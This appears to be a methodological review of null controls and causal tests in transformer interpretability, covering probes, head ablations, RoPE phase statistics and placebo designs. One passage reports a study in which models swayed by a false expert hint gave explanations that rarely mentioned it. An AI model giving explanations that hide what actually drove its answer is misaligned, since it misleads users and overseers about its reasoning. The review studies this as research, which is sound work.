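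The paper uses "dead salmon" for a similar result in a neural network, where an analysis produces an explanation even though the system is known to lack the relevant mechanism. An early example involved saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence a model's output. Adebayo and colleagues showed in 2018 that these maps can still look plausible after the model's weights are randomized.

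Correcting for multiple tests removes the chance correlations in a randomised BERT, but not every false finding. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations, also predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance when trained on the same random network. This effect is real, and more data would make it clearer. Random layers still give different words different vectors, so the probe can learn which words occur in favourable reviews. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute this above-chance accuracy to BERT's training.

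The test in the paper's appendix therefore uses random networks as the baseline instead of chance. An analyst chooses a measure of success, such as probe accuracy, and computes it on the trained model. The analyst then randomises the network many times and repeats the whole method on each version, including training the probe. The trained model's rank among the results gives a p-value through the add-one formula that Phipson and Smyth recommend. Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05 if none of them scores as high as the trained one.

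Three experiments with 100 random networks each show how much the baseline matters:

- **Film-review sentiment in BERT.** Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but no layer differs significantly from the random networks. The advantage over random networks does grow in the later layers.
- **Parts of speech in BERT.** Every layer again does well against a simple baseline. Only the middle layers beat the random networks, and by a smaller margin.
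- **The location of places in Pythia-160m.** Probes predict latitude and longitude from the names of places. In this experiment, the random networks keep the trained token embeddings and randomise only the layers above them.

The third null preserves more than the other two, since it keeps the trained embeddings and randomizes the layers. The embeddings alone account for about 45% of the variance in location. Random layers reduce this to about 38%, while the trained layers increase it slightly, to about 25 standard deviations above the random networks. A fully random network has no trained embeddings, so a comparison with it would have attributed to the layers information that the embeddings already contained.

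The sentiment result shows only that average activations and a linear probe did not separate the trained model from random ones on 1,000 sentences. BERT may still represent sentiment. The paper makes a similar point about parts of speech, where much of the information is in the words themselves and survives random layers. It focuses on the trained model's advantage over the random network.

*Dead Salmons* also recommends several partial nulls. An analyst can randomise a single block of the network, use a checkpoint from early in training, shuffle the labels, or apply a random rotation to the activations. The strength of each null depends on the method being tested. For example, a random rotation preserves all distances and angles between activations, so an ordinary linear probe would do equally well on the rotated activations. A random rotation can therefore only test claims about particular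 neurons or axes.

A fully random network would be too weak a control for Li's claim. Unlike GPT-2, an untrained Pythia model has no working previous-token heads, with previous-token scores of only about 0.01.

### Comparing with other heads

When a claim is about particular heads, an analyst can leave the network unchanged and choose heads at random. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested this on GPT-2 small with a copying task. The model reads four words, then the first three again, and must predict the fourth. Huang removed each of the 144 heads in turn, recorded how much the log-probability of the correct word fell, and used half of the examples to select the five heads with the largest effects.

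On the other half, removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this figure with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and with 1,000 layer-matched sets, which averaged 0.051. A layer-matched set has the same number of heads in each layer as the selected set but excludes the selected heads. No random set in either group reached 0.412, so p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws.

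A pass on this test was almost certain, because the ranking of the heads hardly differed between the two halves of the data (correlation 0.974). The five strongest heads on one half were therefore bound to be among the strongest on the other, while a random draw from about 481 million possible sets of five had almost no chance of matching them. The p-value establishes that the ranking replicates on new examples, but it would have been just as small if the five heads damaged every task equally.

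To test for that, Huang subtracted the heads' effect on an arithmetic task from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139, so about two thirds of the damage to copying also appeared in arithmetic. A comparison with random sets of heads gave p = 0.078. In a single larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, the difference fell to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. The same five-head procedure passed the specificity test on DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, with p = 0.001. Arithmetic is also an awkward comparison because GPT-2 small answered none of the problems correctly, so the measured effect is on the probability of answers it would not have given.

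Comparing against random heads cannot reveal an error that affects all heads alike, because the random heads would be ablated with the same faulty code. Huang found such an error in existing code that was meant to ablate a single head but acted after the network had mixed the outputs of all heads. The top five heads under this code did not overlap with the top five under the corrected version.

A larger study tried to match heads on more than their layer. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, examined vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Researchers often look for the "visual heads" of such a model by ranking heads by how much they attend to the relevant part of an image. Kadir and Sonntag varied the details of this ranking to obtain 12 sets of 100 heads in the model Qwen3-VL-8B, then put every set through two tests:

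- **Necessity.** They stopped the heads from attending to the image and measured how much the probability of the correct answer fell, minus the fall when the image was irrelevant.
- **Steering.** They forced the heads to attend to one region and measured how far the answer followed.

Two of the sets scored 0.116 and 0.126 on necessity, 17 to 19 standard deviations above the average of 250 layer-matched random sets, which was about zero. The corrected p-value was still 0.048, because that is the smallest value possible with 250 draws and a correction for 12 sets. With the 20 draws used for the other sets, the corrected value could not have been lower than 0.57.

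Layer matching doesn't rule out the possibility that masking any heads with high image attention would do the same damage, because the selected heads attend to the image three to six times as much as the layer-matched ones. Kadir and Sonntag therefore drew random sets that matched the selected heads in both layer and image attention, and the necessity effects remained. They also masked the 100 heads with the most image attention, which scored −0.002. The model evidently depends on something in the two selected sets that neither depth nor image attention explains.

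By contrast, none of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than its layer-matched random sets. The set with the highest necessity score reached 0.148 on steering, while its random sets averaged 0.147. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier studies of visual heads each used a single random set as a baseline, but with a spread this wide, a single random set could make almost any set of heads look either special or useless. This finding applies to the strong intervention those studies used. A pilot at lower strength suggested that some selected sets do differ from random ones.

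### Shuffling labels and pairings

A null can also keep the network, its activations and the method of analysis but scramble the information that links them, most simply by shuffling the labels in a probing experiment. Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that a probe's accuracy means little unless it is compared with its accuracy on a control task of matched complexity, since a flexible probe may succeed without help from the representation.

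Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied a shuffled-label null to an intervention. Language models read that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option before answering each multiple-choice question. They then explained their answers. The false hint often changed the answer, but the explanations rarely mentioned it. Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the models still used the hint internally while explaining.

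The method was to find a direction in the model's activations that identified which option the hint had named, erase it, and see whether the start of the explanation changed as if the hint had named another option. In Llama-3.2-3B, the direction predicted activations well, with an R² of about 0.95. Erasing it produced 0.28% of the change that a different hint would have caused. This effect was tiny but reliably larger than the effect of erasing a geometry-matched random direction, drawn to follow the same overall spread as the activations.

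Eftekharizadeh then fitted a second direction by the same procedure after shuffling the labels for which option each hint named. Erasing this direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result failed because a rule fixed in advance required the upper confidence limit of this share to be below 50%.

The two nulls gave different results because they preserve different properties. A random direction has the right general geometry but no connection with the hints. The shuffled-label direction is still a weighted combination of real differences between activations under different hints, so it probably points towards parts of the activation space that respond to changes in the hint, even though the labels are wrong. A researcher who had used only the geometry-matched null would have reported a specific effect of the hint's content.

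The shuffled labels are also an imperfect match for the real data, because shuffling changes which options the procedure compares and makes the comparisons connect more densely. Eftekharizadeh interprets the failure only as a lack of evidence from this intervention. It does not show that the model ignores the hint when it explains itself.

Differences in the size of the intervention can also distort these comparisons. In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the shuffled-label direction changed the activations by about as much as erasing the real one, so the comparison was fair. A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed the test when the intervention replaced the direction's value instead of erasing it. But the edit to the real direction was roughly three times as large as the edit to the shuffled-label direction and twelve times as large as the edit to the random one. Eftekharizadeh warns that this larger edit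 could explain the pass.

Shuffling can also test an alternative explanation, and the result may move in an unexpected direction. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) studied attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. The first token of a text is often one. Kim and colleagues argue that the pattern of attention to a sink creates a dominant direction in the attention head's output. An alternative explanation is that the sink has an unusual value vector, which is the information a head passes on when it attends to a token.

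To test whether the dominant direction depends on a special value vector at the sink, Kim and colleagues kept each text's attention weights and value vectors but randomly permuted which vector belonged to which position. If it did, the direction's alignment with the sink's attention pattern should have fallen. Instead, the alignment rose from 0.062 to 0.196 in an ordinary model and from 0.220 to 0.510 in a model with an added gate on the attention output. It rose in all layers of the first model and 96% of the layers of the second.

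This is good evidence against the sceptic's explanation. It also shows that the pairing of attention and values matters, because trained models align much less with their sinks than they do when the same attention patterns and values are paired at random. This may be because the sink's value vector is unusually small, so almost any replacement gives the sink more influence on the output. A one-sided test for higher alignment in the real model would have given a p-value near one, and an analyst might have wrongly concluded that the attention pattern was irrelevant.

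The permutation resembles Li's shuffle of the rotary columns, since both keep the components and scramble how they combine. Li's pairing-level claim requires the true arrangement to do better than the scrambled ones, so a similar result under scrambling would count against it. Such a result would be consistent with the claim of Kim and colleagues, which only requires the alignment to survive scrambling.

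### How much should a null preserve?

A null is usually harder to beat when it preserves more of the properties that could have produced the result. Beating it also supports a more specific claim. In Huang's study, beating random heads showed that the selected heads mattered for copying, while the harder comparison with arithmetic would have shown that they mattered specifically for copying. Li's attenuation figure for Pythia-410m looks large compared with zero but more modest compared with the scrambled pairings.

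However, a null that preserves more properties is not always harder to beat. Four of the head sets in the study by Kadir and Sonntag failed to beat layer-matched random sets at steering but beat all 20 of the random sets that also matched them in image attention. The averages of those stricter controls ranged from −0.29 to +0.43, so much of this may be noise. Still, preserving a property can lower or raise a null's scores, and an analyst has to run the stricter comparison to find out which.

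A null cannot test a statistic if it preserves everything the statistic depends on. Column permutations therefore cannot test D_head, but they are well suited to testing the phase features that Li uses to explain it. The random-orientation null gives D_head a baseline, but it is unsuitable for testing claims about the phase because it destroys the columns and planes those claims depend on.

| Null | Keeps | Randomises | Explanation it tests |
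|---|---|---|---|
| Random orientation | Singular values of M | Directions of M | Any matrix of this rank would give the same value |
| Fully random network | Architecture, inputs and method | All weights | The method finds this in any network |
| Random layers | The above and the trained embeddings | Weights of the layers | The embeddings already contain the information |
| Random heads | Trained network and number of heads | Which heads | Any heads would do |
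| Layer-matched heads | The above and the layers | Which heads within each layer | Any heads at this depth would do |
| Attention-matched heads | The above and attention to the image | Which heads among similar ones | Any heads that attend to the image would do |
| Column permutation | M and the contents of the rotary block | Pairing and frequencies | Any planes built from these columns would do |
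| Geometry-matched direction | Overall spread of the activations | The direction | Any typical direction would do |
| Shuffled labels | Activations and fitting procedure | Link between activations and labels | The fitting procedure produces the effect |
| Attention–value permutation | Attention weights and value vectors | Which vector belongs to which position | The sink has a special value vector |

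## Can a statistic pass its controls and still not be the mechanism?

A statistic can beat every suitable null and still not describe how a model works. Placebos and permutations test whether a signal is specific to an architectural feature such as RoPE. They don't test whether the trained model uses what the statistic measures. To test that, an analyst has to change the model and observe the effect. An even stronger claim is that the model could not have learned to work without it, since training might have found another solution. To test that claim, an analyst has to block it during training.

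### Removing the phase from one head at a time

To test whether trained models use the RoPE phase, Li set Im(M_t) to zero in every rotary plane of a single head, measured the damage, and repeated this for each head in the three RoPE models. The rotary part of the score then has only cosine terms, so it no longer distinguishes one token back from one token ahead.

Li measured the damage by the model's loss on repeated random sequences, which it can continue only by induction. Breaking a previous-token head that feeds the induction heads should therefore raise this loss.

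| Model | Head with the largest effect | Its rank on previous-token score | Induction loss before | Induction loss after | Li's p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | 5.2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 | 1/384 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 1/384 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 2/1,024 |

These are large effects for one head. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that Pythia-410m gives the correct token falls from about 0.59 to 0.11. In head 5.2, the peak in the average score one token back also flattens, which links the damage to the head's preference for the previous token.

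The head with the highest previous-token score in Llama-3 is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to feed induction. That may be true of Llama-3, but in the two-layer models that Li trained for another experiment, a previous-token head must be in the first layer to feed an induction head.

### How to read the rank p-values

The p-values assume that, if previous-token score were unrelated to the ablation's effect, the most affected head would be equally likely to have any rank by that score. Its chance of ranking first among 384 heads would then be 1/384, or 0.0026, and its chance of ranking first or second among 1,024 would be 2/1,024, or 0.0020. Li tested every head, so these figures have no sampling error.

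Li summarises the result as a top-two head in every model. If that was the prediction, either of two heads would have counted as a success in each Pythia model, and the first two p-values should double to 2/384, or 0.0052. If the test statistic was the rank itself, 1/384 is correct, because no other rank would have been as good. Li says the heads' identity was predicted in advance, but the preregistered questions and predictions do not cover this experiment. The doubled values are safer because "top two" may just be the narrowest description that includes Llama-3.

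The choice matters little. Li multiplies the three p-values and gets a joint figure of about 10⁻⁸. For a fixed prediction of a top-two head in all three models, the product would be about 5 × 10⁻⁸. If ranks are the test statistic, the product isn't a p-value, because many other combinations of ranks have an equally small product. Fisher's method accounts for those combinations and gives a combined p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

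More seriously, the null treats all heads as interchangeable. Researchers already knew that previous-token heads feed induction, so removing almost any important part of such a head might produce the same ranking. The small p-values show that these heads matter for induction, but not that the phase matters more than the rest of the head. Removing an equally large part of Re(M_t) from the same heads would test this, but Li reports no such comparison for the RoPE models. The flattened peak in head 5.2 is better evidence for the phase than the p-values are.

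Removing the phase from a single head changes the induction loss by less than 0.01 for 92% to 99% of heads, depending on the model. Even the other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5 have almost no effect, while a few low-scoring heads raise the loss by up to 0.17. Li found no overall correlation between this score and the size of the effect. Li suggests that the strong heads are redundant, so others compensate when one fails. Removing the phase from several heads at once would test that explanation.

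GPT-2 shows a similar pattern. When Li removed the antisymmetric part of M from one head at a time, the induction loss rose from 0.21 to 1.77 for head 5.1 and by about half for the previous-token head 4.11. Neither D_head nor the antisymmetric fraction predicted which heads would raise the loss when that part was removed. A statistic can therefore identify a type of head without identifying the heads the model depends on.

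The ablation also doesn't test D_head directly. M contains none of Im(M_t), so D_head in head 5.2 stays at 0.61 after the ablation, even though the head no longer works. The imaginary share, by contrast, falls to zero.

### Training a model without the phase

A trained model can depend on something it could have learned to do without. To test whether this was true of the phase, Li trained small models from scratch, each with two attention layers of four heads. Every training sequence had its own random rule for which token follows which, and the next token matched the rule 90% of the time. Because the rule changed with each sequence, memorising it did not help, and the model had to look up what had followed the same token earlier in the sequence. Li recorded how many training steps the models took to learn this.

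Some models trained without a penalty, while others had one of two penalties added to the training loss. One penalty pushed M towards symmetry, and the other pushed the imaginary share towards zero. Each condition had five random seeds. Without a penalty, the ability formed after an average of 600 steps in learned-absolute models and 940 steps in RoPE models.

| Positional scheme | Constraint | Formation time relative to no constraint | One-sided p-value |
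|---|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Symmetric M | 2.9 times | 0.004 |
| RoPE | Symmetric M | 1.66 times | 0.004 |
| RoPE | Phase suppressed | About 1.4 times | 0.008 |

Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.004, which means that every constrained run was slower than every free one. All three delays remain significant after Li's correction for multiple tests. However, every constrained model eventually performed as well as the free ones.

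With the phase suppressed, a previous-token head still formed, with an imaginary share of only 0.005. Its scores had to come from cosine terms, which are the same one token back and one token ahead. Since the causal mask already excludes later tokens, the score only has to be higher at a distance of one than at zero or two. Two planes can produce this pattern over short distances. For example, planes with weights of 3 at frequency 0.56 and −1.2 at frequency 1 give scores of 1.80 for the current token, 1.89 for the previous one and 1.81 for the one before that.

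The RoPE models with a symmetric M are the clearest counterexample to D_head as a mechanism. Their previous-token heads had an antisymmetric fraction of 0.004 to 0.005, so D_head must be close to zero there. Yet the heads' scores varied with distance just as in the free models, because the penalty left the phase intact. An analyst using D_head would classify these heads as non-rotational, although they use RoPE's rotation to find the previous token. The imaginary share would not clearly identify them either, since it was 0.52, barely above the random value of 0.50.

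These experiments refute strict necessity for two-layer models on one artificial task. A large language model might have fewer alternatives because its heads have to do many things at once. Li says the direct test would be constrained pretraining at a larger scale.

The delays are harder to interpret. Li attributes them to abandoning each scheme's default solution, but a penalty can also slow training by interfering with it. In a companion note, Li found that guiding learned-absolute models towards the symmetric solution, without banning the other, took 1.3 times the usual time instead of 2.9 times. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from the ban. A placebo that penalises the imaginary share of a scrambled pairing would also help here, by showing how much an arbitrary constraint of the same form slows training.

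Independent evidence suggests that positional embeddings mainly make learning faster. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) trained half-billion-parameter models, some with RoPE and some with no positional embeddings. The models without positional embeddings could still learn word order from the causal mask, but they predicted text less well throughout training. The gradients towards previous-token attention were also larger with RoPE at the start of training, so a RoPE model can learn that pattern sooner.

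### Does the signature come before the behaviour?

If a head's phase signature appeared before its previous-token behaviour, an analyst might use the signature to predict which heads would become previous-token heads. Li checked whether the signature came first in 22 public training checkpoints each of Pythia-410m and Pythia-160m, following the head in each model that ended up as the main previous-token head.

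In both models, this head's previous-token score rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Over the same interval, its imaginary share rose from about the bottom 4% of the model's heads to the top 10%. Li concludes that the signature and the behaviour appear together at this resolution. Li had also preregistered whether the weights reveal the future previous-token head in advance as a question, and reports that they do not.

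At step 512, the head already attended noticeably to the previous token but ranked low on imaginary share. This is only tentative evidence that the behaviour came first, because percentiles can be misleading this early. The imaginary share has a narrow range, so a tiny change could move a head past most of the others. The two models also saw the same training data in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent runs.

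Timing alone could not have settled the causal question, because the imaginary share and the attention pattern depend on the same query and key weights and would probably change together. The finding does limit how the statistic can be used. It can help describe a trained model but not forecast which heads will become positional.

### Switching RoPE off in a trained model

The placebo on GPT-2 compares separately trained models that differ in data, size and many other respects. Switching off the rotation inside one trained model is a stronger test of specificity because every weight stays the same. If an effect remains with the rotation off, the rotation cannot be producing it while the model runs.

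*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) used this test on an effect that looked specific to RoPE. The paper checked whether transformer layers are interchangeable in two ways, by copying one layer's weights over another's and by swapping the two layers. In Pythia-1.4B and Qwen3-8B, which use RoPE, swapping changed the output much less than copying did. In GPT-2-Medium, which uses learned absolute positions, the two methods largely agreed. Comparing only these models would have suggested that RoPE causes the gap.

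Garcia then set every rotation angle in Qwen3-8B to zero and repeated the measurements on 12 pairs of neighbouring layers. If rotation produced the gap, the ratio of swapping damage to copying damage should have risen towards one, but it fell from 0.304 to 0.259, and the gap widened in 10 of the 12 pairs. The reported sign-test p-value below 0.01 appears to be wrong, since 10 out of 12 gives 0.019 one-sided and 0.039 two-sided. This does not affect the argument, which only requires the gap to persist, not to widen.

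Garcia found support for the same conclusion by training two 152-million-parameter models from scratch that differed only in positional scheme. Their average ratios over all tested layer pairs were almost equal, at 1.24 for absolute positions and 1.26 for RoPE. The gap appeared in both models for neighbouring layers, with median ratios of 0.56 and 0.35. Distance between layers and length of training explained the gap better than the positional scheme did.

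Removing RoPE has its own confounds. Qwen3-8B never trained without rotation, and switching it off changed the model's output probabilities drastically, by an average KL divergence of 2.50. If the gap had vanished, general damage to the model could have been the reason. An effect that survives is easier to interpret, but RoPE may still have helped create it, because RoPE shaped the weights throughout training and switching it off doesn't change them.

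Removing the rotation cannot directly test a statistic computed from weights, because D_head and the imaginary share are identical with the rotation on or off. The test can show whether the behaviour they correlate with needs the rotation. Li's ablation is narrower, because it keeps the cosine terms and changes only one head.

A smaller intervention causes less general damage. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tests whether RoPE causes attention sinks at the start of a text. The researchers rotated the first token's key as if the token were at a random later position and changed nothing else. The sinks did not weaken substantially in any of five models. This is good evidence that the sinks do not depend on the first key's rotation, but it does not test whether they depend on the rotations of other tokens.

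Another way to limit the damage is to retrain the model after removing RoPE, a method Gelberg and colleagues call DroPE. They retrained Llama2-7B on 20 billion tokens, a small fraction of its original training data, and the resulting model handled long texts better than the original with standard RoPE adjustments.

An informal comparison of the two versions of Llama2-7B examined unusually large values in the queries and keys, which earlier research had linked to RoPE. The DroPE version had 39% fewer of them in its queries and 11% fewer in its keys. Setting these values to zero raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 1.3 to about 1,500 in the original, but only from 1.5 to 23 in the DroPE version. Most of the large values therefore remain without RoPE, but the model depends on them much less.

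The retraining that repairs the model also changes its weights. Llama2-7B might have shown some of the 39% reduction after training on the same 20 billion tokens with RoPE left on, but the comparison had no such control. The half-billion-parameter models from the DroPE research would provide a better comparison. Gelberg and colleagues trained one with RoPE for 16 billion tokens, and another with RoPE for 14 billion and without it for the last 2 billion. Counting large values in both models would separate the effect of removing RoPE from the effect of extra training.

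### Rejecting nulls without confirming the claim

Some statistics fail as evidence because they do not depend on the thing claimed. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gives an example involving CKA, a common measure of similarity between two networks' activations. The researchers fitted a map from one Pythia model's activations to another's, then scrambled the map with a random rotation. The map's R² fell from 0.82 to −0.96, but CKA stayed at 0.61 because its formula does not include the map. Similarly, neither shuffling the rotary columns nor deleting the phase changes D_head.

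A statistic can also reject every null while most of the claims based on it remain unconfirmed. The same researchers studied sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of learned features. Analysts often name a feature after a concept that is enriched among its activations, meaning it appears there more often than usual. In this experiment, the concept was the next token, and a feature passed if that token was more than four times as common as usual.

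The researchers tested four kinds of null feature: a random direction, a real feature with its coordinates scrambled, a noisy copy of a real feature, and a feature that almost never activated. They tried each kind in four combinations of model and layer, and all 16 null features failed the enrichment test. They then took the 150 most enriched real features from each combination and removed each feature's contribution from the model. They counted a feature as confirmed if removing it harmed predictions of its own concept significantly more than other predictions.

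Of the 405 features that could be evaluated, 45% passed (95% interval, 29% to 58%), compared with only 0.5% of control features with similar activity but different concepts. Enrichment is therefore informative about what a feature does, but more than half of the enriched features lacked the effect their names imply.

The statistic rejected all 16 nulls, but the researchers acknowledge that this set tests little. None of the nulls scored above 1.2, and the threshold was 4. Even the noisy copies scored only 1.0 to 1.2, although the features they came from scored 137 to 187. In an earlier run with a different definition of the concept, one noisy copy passed with a score of 69.

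The 45% figure also depends on several choices. The researchers fixed their analysis plan before the first controlled run, but made seven changes after seeing its result. That run had already confirmed 46% of enriched features and 7% of controls, so the main contrast does not depend on the changes. The final analysis left out 191 features whose concepts were too rare in the test text. Of these, 118 shared one concept, the fragment "send" from the name "Townsend" in a single article. Counting all 191 as failures would lower the rate to 31%.

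A feature can also fail because the ablation test misses a real effect. As a positive control, the researchers removed directions that, by construction, should affect a given concept. The test detected 90% of these in Pythia-160m, where it confirmed 40% of the enriched features and none of the controls. But in one layer of Pythia-410m, removing such a direction usually harmed the concept less than it harmed other predictions, so a failed ablation there is weak evidence against a feature. Activating features where they were normally inactive confirmed 65% of the 405 features, and 30% passed neither test.

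Li's ablation has no comparable positive control. The strong previous-token heads that showed almost no effect may not use the phase for induction, or other heads may have compensated for them. Without a test case in which several heads are known to share a function, we can't tell how often ablating a single head would miss a real contribution.

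## How should the controls be designed for a new claim?

Bento's statistic ρ is a useful test case because it has strong correlations but few controls. Bento found that heads with a low ρ tend to be induction heads in four RoPE models, but reported no placebo model and no permutation of the pairing. The tests below are all proposals, since nobody appears to have published them for ρ. Their formulas follow from Bento's definition but do not appear in the paper.

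### What ρ measures

RoPE gives a head a different query-key matrix at every distance. Let Δ be the number of tokens back, M(Δ) the matrix at that distance, and P(Δ) = M(Δ) − M the change that the rotation makes. Then

ρ = average over Δ of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖M‖²

where Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. In terms of the rotary planes, the change is

P(Δ) = Σ_t [(cos(Δθ_t) − 1) Re(M_t) − sin(Δθ_t) Im(M_t)]

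A head can have a low ρ for two reasons, only the first of which is specific to the rotation. Its weight may lie in slow planes, which barely turn over the distances sampled, so P(Δ) is small. Or its columns may reinforce one another in M, which makes ‖M‖² large for columns of that length.

| Model | Correlation of ρ with induction score | Where the ten strongest induction heads fall on ρ |
|---|---|---|
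| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | Bottom 14% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | Bottom 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | Bottom 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | Bottom 30% |

Bento argues that induction heads couple weakly to RoPE because they match content, which does not depend on position. On this account, ρ measures a head's capacity to respond to position, and a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. Calling a low ρ necessary is rather strong for Mistral-7B, where one of the ten strongest induction heads is near the 30th percentile.

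The reported p-values, all below 10⁻⁴⁰, are calculated as if heads were independent. But even if a model had only 40 independent heads, the weakest correlation, −0.55, would have a 95% interval of about −0.74 to −0.29. The association is therefore probably real in these models, and the controls have to identify its source.

### A placebo for ρ

To build a placebo, an analyst would insert a fake rotation into GPT-2 or OPT-1.3B. In GPT-2, the analyst would assign the usual RoPE frequencies to the 32 planes of the fake pairing described earlier, then compute a fake ρ over distances from 1 to 1,024. The induction scores would come from the unmodified model. If the fake ρ correlated with these scores about as strongly as the real ρ does in the RoPE models, the association could not be evidence about RoPE.

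The result may not be null, because the denominator ‖M‖² exists in every model and may track induction by itself. Other statistics of M already do in GPT-2, which has no rotation. Li found that induction scores there correlated at +0.57 with the positive share of M's eigenvalues, weighted by size, and at −0.61 with a measure of the eigenvalues' imaginary parts. These correlations are about as strong as the two weaker ones that Bento reports.

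The columns of a GPT-2 head have no fixed basis, so the analyst should repeat the fake rotation in many random bases, each time applying the same random rotation to the query and key columns. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) uses a baseline of this kind, comparing the overlap between the weights of GPT-2's heads with a reference distribution from random orthogonal subspaces.

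For ρ, the average over random bases has an exact form. Let A be the sum of the squared lengths of a head's query columns, B the same sum for its key columns, and n the number of columns. Then

average fake ρ = α + β × A × B / (n‖M‖²)

where α and β depend on the fake frequencies and the distances but are the same for every head. For GPT-2, with the settings above, α is about 0.27 and β about 0.63. A head with random weights has a ratio AB/(n‖M‖²) of about 1, so its fake ρ averages 0.90. If training reduced the ratio to 0.25, the average would fall to 0.43.

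Averaged in this way, the placebo tests only whether AB/‖M‖² tracks induction. That ratio still depends on how the head divides its weight between queries and keys, since stretching a query column and shrinking its key column changes A and B but not M. An analyst can remove this dependence by choosing, among all the equivalent sets of columns, one that makes A × B as small as possible. The ratio then depends only on the singular values σ of M:

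AB / (n‖M‖²) = (Σσ)² / (nΣσ²)

The fake ρ runs from 1/n, when a single direction carries all the weight, to 1, when all n directions carry equal weight. If GPT-2's induction heads concentrate their weight in a few directions, their fake ρ will be low, and the placebo will reproduce the sign of Bento's result without any RoPE. It is not yet known whether these heads concentrate their weight this way.

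Before any of this, an analyst should run a check that takes less work, which is to compute the singular-value ratio in Bento's own four models and correlate it with the same induction scores. A correlation near −0.7 in TinyLlama would mean that an ordinary property of M predicts induction there about as well as ρ does.

The denominator also makes ρ sensitive to some changes in M that don't affect attention. If a change adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, softmax cancels it. Bento acknowledges this weakness but expects weight decay to keep such components small. An analyst could check this by removing the average input vector before computing M.

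### Closer matches

An analyst could pair only a fake block of 16 of the 64 columns in a GPT-2 head, to match Pythia-410m, instead of pairing every column. There are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ possible blocks, so the analyst would draw perhaps 1,000 at random, in random bases, and report the whole distribution of correlations. This would show how often an arbitrary block of that size correlates with behaviour.

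However, the averaged fake ρ ranks the heads in the same order whether the fake block covers 16 columns or 64, because the formula for the average holds for any block size, with different values of α and β. A size-matched block also can't reproduce a block-level confound, however many times the analyst draws one, because GPT-2 has no rotary block.

Models with the same training are a more valuable match. Khan, Gummadi and colleagues (2026), in *Fractional Rotation, Full Potential?*, trained one-billion-parameter models based on Llama-3.2-1B that differ in how much of each head RoPE rotates, and released them. Each training corpus has a set of models with the following settings:

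| Share of the head rotated | 0% | 4% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns rotated, out of 64 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 16 | 32 | 48 | 64 |

The 0% model could serve as the placebo for the other six, since all seven share the same data, size and tokenizer. Comparing GPT-2 with Mistral-7B would change all three. Comparing all seven models would also test whether an effect grows with the share of columns rotated. Li had only two shares to compare, 25% and 100%, and declined to conclude from them that the effect grows.

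The match is not perfect, because the 0% and 4% models reached a higher final loss than the rest. On one version of LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the 0% model trained on educational web text had a perplexity of 26.7, compared with 23.0 for the fully rotary model. The analyst would first have to confirm that the 0% model has induction heads. It would also be best to avoid Khan and colleagues' other one-billion-parameter design, based on Pythia-1B, because its 0% version failed to converge.

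Three other projects offer partial matches:

- *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (2022) compares learned, rotary and ALiBi positions, and no positional embedding, in models trained on 112 billion tokens of the same dataset. If the checkpoints are available, they include a learned-absolute model and a RoPE model with the same training.
- *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) compares pretrained models with RoPE, with ALiBi and with no positional encoding.
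- *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (2022) came with a public release of 1.3-billion-parameter models. The paper covers learned, sinusoidal and ALiBi positions and models with none, but not RoPE. These models could show how much a fake correlation varies among non-rotary schemes.

### A placebo inside the same heads

In a partly rotary model, the columns that RoPE leaves alone can serve as the placebo. Pythia-410m has 48 of them in each head. An analyst would draw 16, give them a fake pairing and the rotary frequencies, and compute a fake ρ with the usual denominator. The training data, the head, its behaviour and ‖M‖² are then identical in the real analysis and the placebo. Together with a column permutation, this would separate three possible sources of a correlation:

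| Comparison within one model | What a difference reflects |
|---|---|
| True pairing and scrambled rotary columns | Which columns share a plane, and at which frequency |
| Scrambled rotary columns and fake-paired non-rotary columns | The rotary block as a group |
| Fake-paired non-rotary columns and no correlation | General properties of the head |

The non-rotary columns can mix freely among themselves without changing any score, so the analyst should again average over many random bases. Rotation at run time may not explain every difference in the second row, because RoPE may also have led training to put content matching into the non-rotary columns.

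Bento's four models rotate every column, so this placebo has to be run on models that rotate only some columns. Khan and colleagues list several. GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia and Qwen3-Next rotate 25% of each head, Phi-2 rotates 40%, and GLM-4.5 and Nemotron-4-340B rotate 50%.

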